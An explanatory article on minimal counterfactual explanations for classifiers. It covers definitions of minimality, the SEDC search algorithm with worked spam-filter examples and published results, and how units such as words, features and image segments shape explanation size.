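# Minimal counterfactual explanations: how search methods choose explanation size

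## What makes a counterfactual explanation minimal

A counterfactual explanation describes how the input to a model would have had to differ for the model to reach a different decision in a single case, such as a refused loan or an email sent to the spam folder. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a loan applicant who was turned down with an annual income of £30,000 but would have been accepted with £45,000. Anyone who can run the model again on an altered application and see whether the decision changes can produce such an explanation without looking inside the model.

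The same refusal usually has several such explanations. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) lists three for a single credit denial: the loan amount was above average, the applicant's income was below average, or both ends of the applicant's credit-score range were below average. Changing the values in any one of these explanations to preset values, such as the averages, would have reversed the decision. Changing the whole application might have reversed it too, but that would tell the applicant almost nothing. Most methods therefore look for a small set of changes, which Wachter and colleagues consider much easier to communicate and understand. Such a set is usually called "minimal", but the word has several meanings in this literature, and an explanation can be minimal in one sense but not in another.

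### The formal problem

Write $x$ for the input and $f$ for the classifier, so that $f(x)$ is the decision to explain. Someone has to fix in advance a set $P$ of permitted changes to $x$. In a text, a permitted change might delete every occurrence of one word. In a loan application, it might replace the applicant's income with the average income, or with some particular higher figure. For a subset $E$ of $P$, let $x_E$ be the input that results from making all the changes in $E$ at once. The problem is to find an $E$ such that

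$$f(x_E) \neq f(x)$$

with as few changes in $E$ as possible. That number, $|E|$, is the explanation size. It means little without its unit, since three words and three segments of an image both give a size of 3.

Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, state the problem more generally. They assign a cost to every possible change to the input and look for the lowest-cost change that produces the desired decision. If the cost is the number of changed features, this is the problem above. The yes/no version, known as "minimum change required", is to decide whether any change with cost at most $k$ produces the desired decision.

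Most classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold, and a counterfactual explanation depends only on whether the score crosses that threshold. A feature can therefore account for much of the score without affecting the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues construct a system with three features, each equal to 0 or 1, which gives a positive decision when the score is at least 1. The score is $A_1 + A_2 + 10A_1A_3 + 10A_2A_3$, or 22 when all three features equal 1. SHAP, a popular method for dividing a score among the features, assigns 10 to $A_3$ and 6 to each of the others. Yet setting $A_3$ to 0 leaves a score of 2, so the decision stays positive. The decision changes only when $A_1$ and $A_2$ are both set to 0.

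### Valid, irreducible and minimum-size

A set of changes $E$ is *valid* if $f(x_E) \neq f(x)$. It is *irreducible* if it is valid and no proper subset of it is valid, so undoing any of the changes restores the original decision. It is *minimum-size* if it is valid and no valid set of permitted changes has fewer members.

For text, the first two conditions date from 2014. *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, by Martens and Provost, defined an explanation as a set of words whose removal changes a document's class, when removing only part of the set does not. The paper also introduced a search method called SEDC. Fernández-Loría and colleagues extended the definition to other kinds of data by setting features to preset values, such as the population average, instead of removing words.

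Every minimum-size explanation is irreducible, because any smaller valid set within it would be a valid explanation with fewer changes. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*, and Bertossi (2020), in *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification*, point out that an irreducible explanation need not be minimum-size. In the credit denial above, the explanation that cites both ends of the credit-score range is irreducible because neither of its two changes is enough alone. But changing income alone would also have reversed the decision, so the smallest explanation has one change.

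Showing that an explanation is minimum-size requires examining more of $P$ than showing that it is irreducible. Irreducibility can be established by checking only the explanation's own subsets, whereas establishing minimum size requires ruling out every smaller combination of permitted changes, including combinations that share no changes with the explanation.

Some generated explanations fail even the weaker test. In one example from *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (2023), the explanation includes a change of occupation even though the other changes flip the decision on their own.

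An input can have more than one minimum-size explanation. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives the example of a classifier with three binary features that outputs 1 when the first two are both 1, or when the third is 1. For the input (1, 0, 0), changing either the second or the third feature flips the output. Each change is a minimum-size explanation, so a search that returns only one omits the other.

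A valid explanation can also become invalid when more changes are added. In a small table that Bertossi uses, the input is (0, 1, 1) and changing the second feature flips the decision. Changing either of the other features as well still flips it, but changing all three restores the original decision. This cannot happen with a *monotone* model, one whose score moves in only one direction as changes accumulate.

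### What papers mean by "minimal"

Different groups of researchers settled on different vocabularies for these properties, and the same word can land in different columns.

| Source | Valid | Irreducible | Minimum-size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martens and Provost | (no separate term) | minimal | minimum-sized |
| Fernández-Loría and colleagues | causal | irreducible | shortest, smallest |
| Bertossi | counterfactual explanation | s-explanation | c-explanation |
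| Blanc and colleagues | counterfactual | minimal | optimal |
| Ignatiev and colleagues | weak contrastive explanation | subset-minimal | cardinality-minimal |

Other authors use "minimal" in the sense of the right-hand column. In *Explaining ELH Concept Descriptions through Counterfactual Reasoning* (2023), which applies counterfactuals to a formal logic for describing concepts, the definition headed "Minimal Changes" requires that no other candidate be closer to the original. This is a much stronger condition than irreducibility because it covers all candidates. Whether "our method returns minimal explanations" means that nothing shorter exists therefore depends on the paper's definition.

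### Number of changes and size of changes

There is a further ambiguity, because "as little change as possible" can refer to how many things change or to how far they move. Suppose that the lender in the opening example would have accepted either of these applications:

- Income of £45,000 instead of £30,000: one change, £15,000 in total.
- Income of £36,000 instead of £30,000, and £4,000 less debt: two changes, £10,000 in total.

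A search that minimises the number of changes returns the higher income alone, while one that minimises the total in pounds returns the combination. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds both approaches among existing methods, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, puts both measures under the heading "minimality". The combination may well be irreducible, meaning that neither the smaller rise in income nor the debt repayment would have been enough alone. Any explanation with the smallest possible total is irreducible, since dropping an unnecessary change would lower the total, but it can still contain more changes than the minimum.

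The example also shows that definitions of "irreducible" can disagree. Here the term refers to a particular set of changes, with the new values fixed. Bertossi's set-inclusion test compares only which features change, not their new values. By that test, the combination of income and debt is reducible, because a large enough rise in income suffices alone. The two definitions agree whenever each feature has only one alternative value, as with a word that is either present or deleted.

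Adding up magnitudes works for pounds. It is less obvious what to do with pounds and years of employment. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by the feature's median absolute deviation, $\mathrm{MAD}_k$, which is the typical distance of people's values from the median value, and then sum:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

A shift of £5,000 therefore counts for little in a population whose incomes vary widely. Sums of absolute differences like this one (the L1 norm) do not count changes, but they tend to favour solutions in which most features stay the same, whereas sums of squared differences favour many small shifts. Wachter and colleagues show the effect on a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. For each of five students, they looked for the changes that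 would give an average prediction. With squared differences, scaled for the spread of each feature, the explanation changed both the grade average and the exam score for every student, and also race for the two Black students. With the L1 measure, the grade average dropped out for all five, leaving three explanations of size 1 and two of size 2. Five students are only an illustration, but changing the distance formula shortened every explanation while the network stayed the same.

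*NICE* (2021), which presents a method for generating counterfactuals, notes the criticism that the number of changed features is a very rough measure of distance. For example, raising income by £100 and raising it by £100,000 each count as one change.

The distinction disappears for some data. *Explaining ELH Concept Descriptions through Counterfactual Reasoning* makes this point about its logic, where a concept either holds or does not. Deleting words from a message is similar if every deletion counts the same, which makes text convenient for studying explanation size by itself.

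### A spam filter with four words

Consider a spam filter that gives a certain message a score of 10 and labels a message spam at 5 or more. To change the label, the score has to fall by more than 5. The only permitted changes are deletions of four words, and deleting one word at a time has these effects:

- "winner" lowers the score by 3
- "click" lowers it by 1.5
- "free" lowers it by 1
- "prize" lowers it by 1

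The effects add up, except for those of "free" and "prize". Either word is enough for the filter to count the message as a promotion, which adds 4 points to the score. Deleting only one of them lowers the score by 1, because the other word keeps those 4 points in place. Deleting both lowers it by 1 + 1 + 4 = 6.

No single deletion is valid, since the largest fall is 3. These are all the larger combinations:

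| Words deleted | Fall | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| winner, click | 4.5 | 5.5 | still spam |
| winner, free | 4 | 6 | still spam |
| winner, prize | 4 | 6 | still spam |
| click, free | 2.5 | 7.5 | still spam |
| click, prize | 2.5 | 7.5 | still spam |
| free, prize | 6 | 4 | valid, minimum-size |
| winner, click, free | 5.5 | 4.5 | valid, irreducible |
| winner, click, prize | 5.5 | 4.5 | valid, irreducible |
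| winner, free, prize | 9 | 1 | valid, reducible |
| click, free, prize | 7.5 | 2.5 | valid, reducible |
| all four | 10.5 | −0.5 | valid, reducible |

The set {free, prize} is minimum-size because it is valid and no single word is valid alone. It is also the only valid pair. "Free" and "prize" are the two least important words in the message when each word is judged separately.

The set {winner, click, free} is irreducible. Putting any one of its words back leaves a fall of 4.5, 4 or 2.5, none of which is enough, so the explanation needs all three words. A two-word explanation exists, but it contains "prize", which is not in this set, so trimming the set could not have produced it.

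The set {winner, free, prize} is reducible because putting "winner" back into the message does not restore the spam label. Yet deleting these three words lowers the spam score more than deleting any other three. A large drop in the score therefore doesn't show that every deletion was needed.

This filter is monotone, meaning that deleting another word never raises the score. Irreducible and minimum-size explanations differ here because of how "free" and "prize" overlap, and such a difference can arise without an erratic model.

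### What a practitioner has to decide

Before the search begins, someone has to decide what counts as one change, because this choice can alter an explanation's size even when the model and its decision stay the same. In the credit denial, the two ends of the credit-score range are separate columns in the data, so the credit-score explanation has size 2. An applicant would probably see the range as a single fact about their credit score, which would make the explanation as short as the one about income.

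The size of the explanation a user sees may also depend on the search method as much as on the model. All 15 combinations of four words are easy to try by hand, but a message with 100 different words has about $10^{30}$. An exact method need not try them all, but finding a guaranteed minimum is still computationally hard for many kinds of model. Artelt and colleagues observe that most existing methods are heuristics, which usually return a valid explanation but cannot guarantee that it is the best one.

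The remaining decision is how much size should matter. *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018) uses an explanation's size as a proxy for how interpretable it is. *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks* (2024) lists few changes as one aim among several. The altered input should also stay close to the original, leave alone whatever the person cannot change, and be plausible, meaning that it resembles the data the model is meant to handle. These aims can conflict, and *NICE* cites earlier studies that found a trade-off between few changes and plausibility. Even when they do not conflict, counting changes may fail to separate options that matter very differently to the person concerned. In *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a woman refused a mortgage by her bank might hear that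 she should earn $10,000 more or that she should get a master's degree, each of which counts as one change.

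## Adding one feature at a time until the decision changes

The most direct way to find the smallest set of words is to delete each word in turn, then each pair, then each group of three, and to stop when the decision changes. Martens and Provost consider this workable for very short documents such as search queries and Twitter posts, but there are soon too many combinations to check. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, tried it on a model that predicts a person's gender from the films they have watched. For a user who had watched 34 films, it took almost two hours to find the smallest explanation, which contained six of them. For another user, with 151 films, the program ran out of memory after four rounds, with more than 20 million combinations to check.

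SEDC (Search for Explanations for Document Classification), which Martens and Provost published together with their definition of an explanation, tests far fewer combinations. It uses the classifier's score to choose which sets of words to test. If deleting one word lowers the spam score a lot, it next tries sets that contain that word. This makes it a *best-first search*, which keeps all the partial explanations it has tested and always extends the one with the best score so far. A *greedy search* makes the change that looks best now and never reconsiders it. In practice the two often behave alike, because a best-first search goes back to an earlier set only when that set has a better score than the newest ones.

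### The algorithm line by line

The published pseudocode has 30 lines. It takes a document, a classifier that produces a score, and a limit on the number of rounds.

1. Lines 1 and 2 run the classifier on the unchanged document and store its class and score.
2. Lines 3 to 5 set up an empty list of explanations and an empty list of partial sets, meaning sets of words whose deletion has not changed the class.
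3. Lines 6 to 15 delete each word on its own. If the class changes, the word goes on the list of explanations. If not, it goes on the list of partial sets, along with the new score.
4. Line 16 starts a loop that runs at most 30 times.
5. Line 17 picks the partial set whose deletion has moved the score furthest towards a different class.
6. Line 18 forms every set that consists of this partial set plus one more word from the document.
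7. Line 19 drops any new set that contains an explanation already on the list. If deleting "hate" and "furious" is enough, there is no point in testing "hate", "furious" and "never".
8. Lines 20 to 29 run the classifier on each of the remaining new sets and add it to one of the two lists, as in step 3. Line 30 closes the loop.

Each pass through the loop is an *expansion*.

The search has no target size, and none of these steps depends on explanation size. Line 17 compares partial sets by score alone, so the search may extend a set of five words before it extends a single word. The size of the resulting explanation depends on which sets the search extends first and when it stops.

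The limit on the loop also indirectly caps the size of an explanation. Each expansion adds only one word, so after 30 expansions no set can have more than 31 words. Martens and Provost must have used a higher limit in some of their own experiments, since the explanation for one of their web pages has 35 words.

The pseudocode also has no line that removes a partial set from the list after the search extends it, so line 17 can pick the same set repeatedly. Ramon and colleagues added a step that prevents this.

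Line 19 only stops the search from adding superfluous words to an explanation that is already on the list. If the search finds a larger set before the smaller explanation it contains, the larger set goes on the list and no later line removes it. The order of the search therefore affects both the length of the explanations and whether they are irreducible.

### A run on the spam message

The spam message from the previous section scores 10, and its label changes only if the score falls by more than 5. No single deletion lowers it that much, so all four words go on the list of partial sets.

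The table shows the next steps if the search skips sets it has already tested and breaks ties alphabetically. The numbers in brackets are decreases in the score.

| Expansion | Set extended | New sets tested | Explanations recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | winner (3) | with click (4.5), with free (4), with prize (4) | none |
| 2 | winner, click (4.5) | with free (5.5), with prize (5.5) | {winner, click, free} and {winner, click, prize} |
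| 3 | winner, free (4) | with prize (9) | {winner, free, prize} |
| 4 | winner, prize (4) | none | none |
| 5 | click (1.5) | with free (2.5), with prize (2.5) | none |
| 6 | click, free (2.5) | with prize (7.5) | {click, free, prize} |
| 7 | click, prize (2.5) | none | none |
| 8 | free (1) | with prize (6) | {free, prize} |

The search first succeeds on the second expansion, with three words. Stopping there gives an irreducible explanation of size 3, although a two-word explanation exists. On the third expansion, the search records the reducible set {winner, free, prize}. Line 19 does not catch this because {free, prize} is not yet on the list. A separate trimming step, which Martens and Provost also describe, would remove "winner". The search finds the minimum-size explanation, {free, prize}, only on the eighth expansion.

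By then the search has tested 14 of the 15 possible combinations, leaving only the deletion of all four words. Trying all single words and then all pairs would have taken at most 10 tests. Following the score kept the search from the shortest explanation for as long as possible here, though the comparison is very different for a long document.

Run exactly as published, the pseudocode would never have reached that result. After the second expansion, {winner, click} is still the partial set with the largest fall, so line 17 would select it again for each of the remaining 28 expansions, and line 19 would discard both of its extensions every time.

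### Why the method works for linear models

For one important class of models, the first explanation that SEDC finds is always minimum-size. In a linear model the score is a constant plus a separate contribution from each word:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$$

$x_j$ is the value for word $j$ in the document, such as the number of times it occurs, and $\beta_j$ is its weight in the model. Deleting the word sets $x_j$ to 0, which lowers the score by $w_j = \beta_j x_j$ regardless of which other words have already been deleted.

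We number the words so that $w_1 \geq w_2 \geq w_3$ and so on. Let $k$ be the smallest number for which deleting the first $k$ words changes the class. The proof has two parts.

No explanation can have fewer than $k$ words. For any given size, the set of top-ranked words lowers the score the most. The top $k-1$ words do not lower it enough to change the decision, so no other set of $k-1$ or fewer words can.

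SEDC also reaches the top $k$ words directly. If no single word is enough, it extends word 1, which has the largest fall. The best resulting pair is {1, 2}, and nothing else on the list can have a larger fall, so the search extends that pair next. The same reasoning applies at each step, so after $k-1$ expansions the search tests the top $k$ words and records them as an explanation. Every set it tested in earlier rounds had fewer than $k$ words and could not have been valid.

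Martens and Provost argue by contradiction. A smaller explanation would have to lower the score by more than the same number of top-ranked words do, which is impossible. The result requires a loop limit high enough to reach $k$ words. It covers both word counts and tf-idf values, which multiply a word's frequency in the document by a measure of how rare the word is elsewhere. It still holds if the model converts its linear score into a probability, because the conversion preserves the order of the scores. It does not extend to a system that combines several linear classifiers to choose among several classes, since the outcome then depends on more than one set of weights.

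Suppose we make the spam filter linear by removing the rule that adds 4 points when either "free" or "prize" is present, and the message still scores 10 because of its other content. Deleting "free" and "prize" together now lowers the score by only 2. The best pair, "winner" and "click", lowers it by 4.5, which is not enough to change the decision, so the smallest explanation has three words. SEDC still finds {winner, click, free} and {winner, click, prize} on its second expansion, but both are now the smallest possible.

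Up to that point the search has tested nine altered messages, and both versions of the filter give each one the same score. A user could not tell from these scores whether three words is the minimum. The scores first differ on the third expansion, when the search deletes "winner", "free" and "prize". The original filter gives the remaining message a score of 1, and the linear filter gives it 5, which still counts as spam.

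### Redundant evidence

The two filters differ in whether their evidence is redundant. In the original filter, "free" and "prize" can substitute for each other, so the search ranks both last when it tests each alone. It then gives the pair low priority, because it chooses which sets to extend by how much they have already lowered the score.

SEDC's explanation can exceed the minimum by much more than one word. A message might have 50 different words, where deleting "free" or "prize" alone lowers the score by 0.1 but deleting both lowers it by 6. Deleting any of the other 48 words lowers it by 0.3. The score again has to fall by more than 5. SEDC adds the 0.3-point words one at a time until it has 17, which lower the score by 5.1. This explanation is irreducible, since any 16 of those words lower the score by only 4.8, but it is more than eight times as long as the minimum explanation, which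 contains only "free" and "prize".

Redundancy can even make the first explanation reducible. In the three-feature system of Fernández-Loría and colleagues from the previous section, setting $A_3$ to 0 lowers the score by 20, while setting $A_1$ or $A_2$ to 0 lowers it by 11, so SEDC extends $A_3$ first. Setting either of the other features to 0 as well brings the score down to 1, which is still just enough for a positive decision. The search then adds the last feature and returns all three, although setting only $A_1$ and $A_2$ to 0 would have changed the decision.

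Some interactions between words do not cause this problem. If a filter reacts to the phrase "click here", deleting either word removes the phrase's whole contribution, so SEDC measures the full effect in the first round. Deleting the second word as well achieves nothing more, so there is no reason to add it. SEDC measures every remaining word again after each deletion, which helps when words work only in combination but not when each word is sufficient on its own.

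Given unlimited time, SEDC would still reach a minimum-size explanation, provided it doesn't extend the same set twice. Every smaller part of such an explanation fails to change the class, so it stays on the list until SEDC extends it. Ramon and colleagues trace the missing guarantee for nonlinear models to the cut-off, which they note can also leave superfluous words in the explanation. Their version stops at the first explanation it finds, or after 50 iterations or two minutes, and allows at most 30 features. In their comparison with two other methods, SEDC sometimes failed to find any explanation for nonlinear models, which they attribute to its heuristic search.

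For users who want only the shortest explanations, Martens and Provost suggest adding *branch and bound*, which keeps track of the shortest explanation found so far and discards all longer sets. This can remove large parts of the search once a short explanation has been found, but it does not change which sets come first. On the spam message it would discard nothing before the eighth expansion, because every explanation found until then has three words.

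### How many queries the search needs

Almost all of the cost of SEDC lies in running the classifier. For a document with 200 different words, the first round takes 200 queries, one for each word. Extending a one-word set takes at most 199 more, and extending a larger set takes slightly fewer. Thirty expansions therefore need at most

$$200 + 30 \times 199 = 6{,}170$$

queries. If every expansion lengthens the same set, as happens with a linear model, the total is 5,735. Testing every pair of words would take 19,900 queries, and testing every group of three would take another 1.3 million.

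Vocabulary size does not affect how much computation the search needs, because the search deletes only words that occur in the document. Martens and Provost estimate that the computation for a linear model is roughly proportional to the explanation size multiplied by the number of different words in the document. They point out that a version written only for linear models could need much less. It could rank the words once and delete them in order, with about one query for each deleted word.

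With a nonlinear model, the search may have to return to earlier sets, and the worst-case running time grows exponentially unless the number of expansions is limited. A limit makes the running time predictable, but 30 expansions cover only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations in a 200-word document. If two words provide redundant evidence for the decision and both rank near the bottom in the first round, the search is unlikely to extend either of them before it stops.

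### Five possible goals

Whether any of this counts as a failure depends on what the user wanted. Martens and Provost list five goals that a search might have:

- find at least one minimum-size explanation;
- find all irreducible explanations;
- find all explanations below a given size;
- find a given number of explanations, perhaps only one, as quickly as possible;
- find as many explanations as possible in a fixed time.

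They designed SEDC to find one or more irreducible explanations in reasonable time, which is closest to the last two goals. Ramon and colleagues adopted the first goal but stopped SEDC at its first success, which fits the fourth. For a linear model, the first and fourth goals coincide. On the original spam filter, stopping at the first success gives an explanation of three words instead of two.

In their experiments, Martens and Provost stopped extending sets once they had ten explanations. That can happen quickly, because a partial set may need only one more word, and many different words may complete it. For one web page, the first three explanations have seven words each and share six of them. Ten such explanations may all come from the same small part of the search, so finding them is weak evidence that no shorter one exists elsewhere.

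Martens and Provost propose six measurements for comparing search methods. The first is the share of documents for which the search finds an explanation. The second is the average number of words in the smallest explanation found for each document. The third and fourth are the number of smallest explanations and the number of explanations of any size. The last two are the time taken to find the first explanation and the time taken to produce the full list. None of the six measures accuracy, because the search already confirms that the class has changed by running the classifier on every altered document. The measurements also do not compare the smallest explanation found with the smallest that exists.

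### Results on web pages and newsgroups

The main experiment used 25,706 web pages, half of them labeled "adult", from a firm that helps advertisers keep their ads away from objectionable content. The vocabulary had 73,730 words. Martens and Provost trained two support vector machines, a standard type of text classifier at the time. The linear one classified 96.2% of the test pages correctly, and the nonlinear one, which used an RBF kernel, classified 93.3% correctly.

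In their second experiment, Martens and Provost used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 20,000 posts with a vocabulary of 26,214 words. They grouped the posts into seven broad categories, such as computers and science, and trained one linear and one nonlinear classifier to separate each category from the rest. The ranges in the table are across these seven categories.

| Data and classifier | Most words allowed | Share explained | Words in smallest explanation found | Time to first explanation |
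|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, linear | 30 | 84% | 15.1 | 3 seconds |
| Web pages, nonlinear | 30 | 82% | 11.1 | 169 seconds |
| Newsgroups, linear | 10 | 89–98% | 1.8–3.1 | 0.02–0.08 seconds |
| Newsgroups, nonlinear | 10 | 82–97% | 1.8–3.3 | 0.14–1.30 seconds |

Martens and Provost say their explanations are often about a dozen words long. That fits their explanations for web pages, but those for newsgroup posts were much shorter. For example, the classifier put a medical post about organ donation in the category that contains the atheism newsgroup. Deleting "atheist" alone changed the classification, as did deleting "god" and "believe" together.

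For web pages, the linear model's average of 15.1 is the average of true minimum sizes, because the search provably finds a smallest explanation for linear models. The nonlinear model's average of 11.1 is only an upper limit on the average minimum size, since the search may have missed shorter explanations. Branch and bound left both averages unchanged.

Both figures also leave out the hardest pages, about one in six, which had no explanation within the 30-word limit. The average over all pages would therefore be higher. According to Martens and Provost, some of these pages contain a great many words that each point weakly to adult content, and others contain many words that each point to it strongly. One page needed about 40 deletions before its class changed. For such pages, they suggest showing the user the best partial set found, although deleting it would not change the decision.

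Pages that the linear classifier had wrongly labelled as adult were easier to explain than those it had labelled correctly. With the same 30-word limit, the search explained 90.3% of the wrong labels and 76.0% of the correct ones, using an average of 9.2 and 15.3 words respectively. One page got its wrong label because of two words, "searches" and "airline". Martens and Provost welcome this result because people most want explanations for errors. For all 46 adult pages that the classifier had missed, the search also found words whose deletion would have produced the adult label. On one page with 198 different words, these were "watch" and "bikini".

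Martens and Provost calculate that each explanation uses about 0.01% of the classifier's vocabulary. The share is larger when measured against the page being explained, which is the more natural comparison. For four pages with the adult label, the paper prints the first explanations in full. They contain four to eight words each, from pages with 36 to 89 different words, or roughly 4% to 17%. Explanations for different pages seldom use the same words. The explanations for 100 pages used 810 different words in all, and a general list of the model's most heavily weighted words would need more than 2,000 entries before it covered an explanation for even half of the pages.

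These results reflect the hardware and classifiers of their time. Martens and Provost ran SEDC in Matlab on a desktop PC, and they attribute the long times for nonlinear web-page explanations to the slow classifier, not to the search revisiting earlier sets. The classifiers treated each document as an unordered collection of words, so these experiments cannot establish how often redundant evidence misleads the search in a modern neural network, which can respond to phrases and context.

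Martens and Provost checked whether shorter explanations existed for their own nonlinear models. They tried replacing two words in an explanation with one other word from the document, then three with two, and so on up to five. The first step would work on the spam message, because replacing "winner" and "click" with "prize" turns {winner, click, free} into {free, prize}. In their experiments, the search shortened fewer than 1% of the explanations, by one word each, and took up to two hours per explanation.

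That result is encouraging, but the check was narrow because they skipped it whenever there were more than 5,000 combinations to try. By their own formula, two-for-one swaps exceed that limit in any document with more than 102 different words, and three-for-two swaps exceed it in any document with more than 35. Several of the web pages in the paper have well over 102 different words, so the check could not have covered even two-for-one swaps there.

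## Deciding what counts as one change

When SEDC deletes a word from a document, it deletes every occurrence and counts one change. If a web page contains "free" nine times, deleting the word adds one to the explanation's size. Counting each occurrence separately would add nine, even though the page, classifier and decision are the same.

The unit can also affect how easily a search finds a short explanation. In the spam message, SEDC needed eight expansions to reach {free, prize}, because deleting either word alone lowers the score by only 1. If the two words were adjacent and "free prize" counted as one unit, deleting it would lower the score by 6, and SEDC would find it in the first round as an explanation of size 1. Grouping words this way works only if someone knows in advance which words belong together. It also rules out explanations that contain only one of the two words, such as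 {winner, click, free}.

Tabular data raises the same problem. *FCx* (2026), which presents a counterfactual method for such data, counts the features whose values changed. That number depends on what the software treats as a feature. Programmers often store occupation as a set of 0/1 columns, one for each possible occupation. Changing "clerk" to "teacher" then alters two columns, so the size is 1 if the software treats occupation as a single feature and 2 if it counts each column separately.

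### Deleting, replacing and resetting

The permitted operation affects the size of an explanation as much as the unit does. In the linear version of the spam filter, the smallest explanation that uses only deletions removes three words. Suppose the search may replace words instead, and the filter gives "meeting" a weight of −2.5 because the word is common in genuine email. Replacing "winner" with "meeting" lowers the score by 3 + 2.5 = 5.5, so one change is enough.

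If deleting a word lowers a linear model's score by $w_j$, replacing it with one occurrence of a word of weight $\beta_r$ lowers the score by

$$w_j - \beta_r$$

Replacement therefore lowers the score more than deletion if the new word has a negative weight, and less if it has a positive one. If the filter gives "champion" a weight of 2.5, swapping it for "winner" lowers the score by only 0.5. A search that may use any word, including neutral ones with a weight of 0, never needs more changes than deletion does, but one limited to words that fit the sentence may need more.

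When a search resets features to default values instead of deleting words, the choice of default affects which explanations are valid. The loan applicant from the first section earned £30,000 and needed £45,000. If the default is the average income of £33,000, resetting income doesn't change the refusal, so income alone is not a valid explanation. It would be valid if the search could change income to £45,000 instead. When the default is the average, an applicant who already earns that amount could never receive an explanation that includes income, because resetting it would change nothing.

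Methods that can move features to many different values also produce explanations of widely varying size. *Improving Decision Sparsity* (2024) applied several methods to logistic regression models, including one for the Adult dataset of census records. For that model, explanations from Growing Spheres changed 14 features on average, and those from DiCE changed 2.19.

### Pixels and segments

A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so testing each one separately would take SEDC 50,176 queries in the first round alone. The explanation would also be hard to read. Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, point out that single pixels typically mean nothing to people. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025), which studies explanations made up of the image parts sufficient for a decision, adds that selecting individual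 pixels can produce highly fragmented regions.

Vermeire and Martens adapted SEDC to images by dividing each image into segments, or groups of neighbouring pixels, and "removing" a segment by painting over it. The search is otherwise nearly the same as for text. It stops at its first success, and if several sets succeed at the same step, it chooses the one with the largest fall in score. The journal version, *Explainable image classification with evidence counterfactual* (Vermeire, Brughmans and colleagues, 2022), includes a photograph of a chihuahua divided into 37 segments. Blurring two of them near the nose changes the label to "French bulldog". Finding this pair takes at least 73 queries, 37 for the single segments and 36 for the pairs that extend the best one.

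The segmentation determines which explanation sizes are possible. With 37 segments, an explanation has a size between 1 and 37, and it can't show anything smaller than a segment. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each segment averages about 1,356 pixels. The position of the boundaries also affects the explanation's size. If a classifier changes its decision only when the whole nose disappears, the explanation has size 1 when the nose lies within one segment and size 2 when a boundary runs through it.

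For a monotone model and a fixed fill colour, merging segments can never increase the minimum size. If we start with a minimum-size explanation under the finer division and remove every merged segment that contains any part of it, we remove at most as many segments as before, and removing the extra pixels can't restore the original decision. But we also remove more of the image. In the extreme case, the whole image is one segment, and if blanking it changes the decision, the explanation has size 1 but doesn't show which part of the image mattered. A coarser segmentation can therefore make explanations look shorter while making them less precise.

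Vermeire and colleagues compared three ways to divide an image: equal squares and two algorithms, SLIC and quickshift, that group pixels by colour and position. They preferred quickshift because, in a picture of a chihuahua, it gave the tongue, forehead, nose, muzzle and ears their own segments, while some SLIC segments mixed the dog with the background. They based this preference on their own judgement of example pictures. They note that the area of an explanation is easy to measure but does not indicate how clear the explanation is to a user.

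The number of segments also matters. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes segmentations with a few hundred segments, where two segments would usually cover much less of the picture than two out of 37. *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (2024) forms segments from a neural network's internal activations, and in one of its examples a person gets a separate segment only after the number of clusters increases. ReX, the tool behind *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), uses smaller units as the search proceeds. It starts with four parts, tests combinations of them and divides the successful ones further, until it can rank individual pixels.

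### What it means to remove part of an image

Removing a segment from an image leaves a hole that the software has to fill, whereas deleting a word just shortens the text. Filling the hole with a fixed colour has little effect if the image is already close to that colour, as with black on a dark image. Vermeire and colleagues tried four alternatives: blurring, random values, the mean colour, and inpainting, which fills the hole based on its surroundings. They chose blurring because it changes the image least. The choice of fill can also affect the new label. In the 2020 preprint, filling parts of a warplane with an average colour produced the label "wing". In the journal version, blurring the body of a warplane produced "hummingbird".

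Vermeire and colleagues tested whether other methods would select equally effective segments. For 200 images, they had three methods each choose as many segments as SEDC had used. LIME and SHAP estimate each segment's importance from many altered images, and occlusion ranks segments by the effect of removing each one alone. Removing the top-ranked segments changed the label in 29.1% of cases for LIME, 44.75% for SHAP and 35.5% for occlusion. Where SEDC had needed more than one segment, occlusion's rate fell to 15.75%. In a linear model with two classes, removing the top-ranked segments would always succeed. The effects of removing segments from these images evidently did not add up, so it was useful to re-measure after each removal.

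SEDC's explanations were not always irreducible. In the preprint, Vermeire and Martens checked every smaller subset for 100 images of cats and could shorten two explanations, while two more were unresolved after 15 seconds. In the later test of 1,000 images with 20 different labels, 195 explanations were reducible, by an average of 39%. The later test is the better guide because it was larger and more varied, so a reported size in segments may well be too high even for the segmentation used.

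Some decisions have no explanation if removal is the only permitted operation. Vermeire and colleagues tested a variant of SEDC that searches for removals that change the classifier's output to a chosen label. They ran it on 2,121 misclassified images, with the correct label as the target, and it succeeded for 86% of them within 15 seconds. One failure was a photograph of a computer mouse that the classifier had labelled "desktop computer". Even after the search removed everything except the mouse, the label did not change to "mouse".

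Adding material could solve such cases, but it can also make size meaningless. Vermeire and colleagues observe that adding a zebra to any image turns it into a picture of a zebra, so every image would have an explanation of size 1. Other image methods allow additions and use different units. *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) replaces regions with regions from other images, and *V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to edit concepts step by step.

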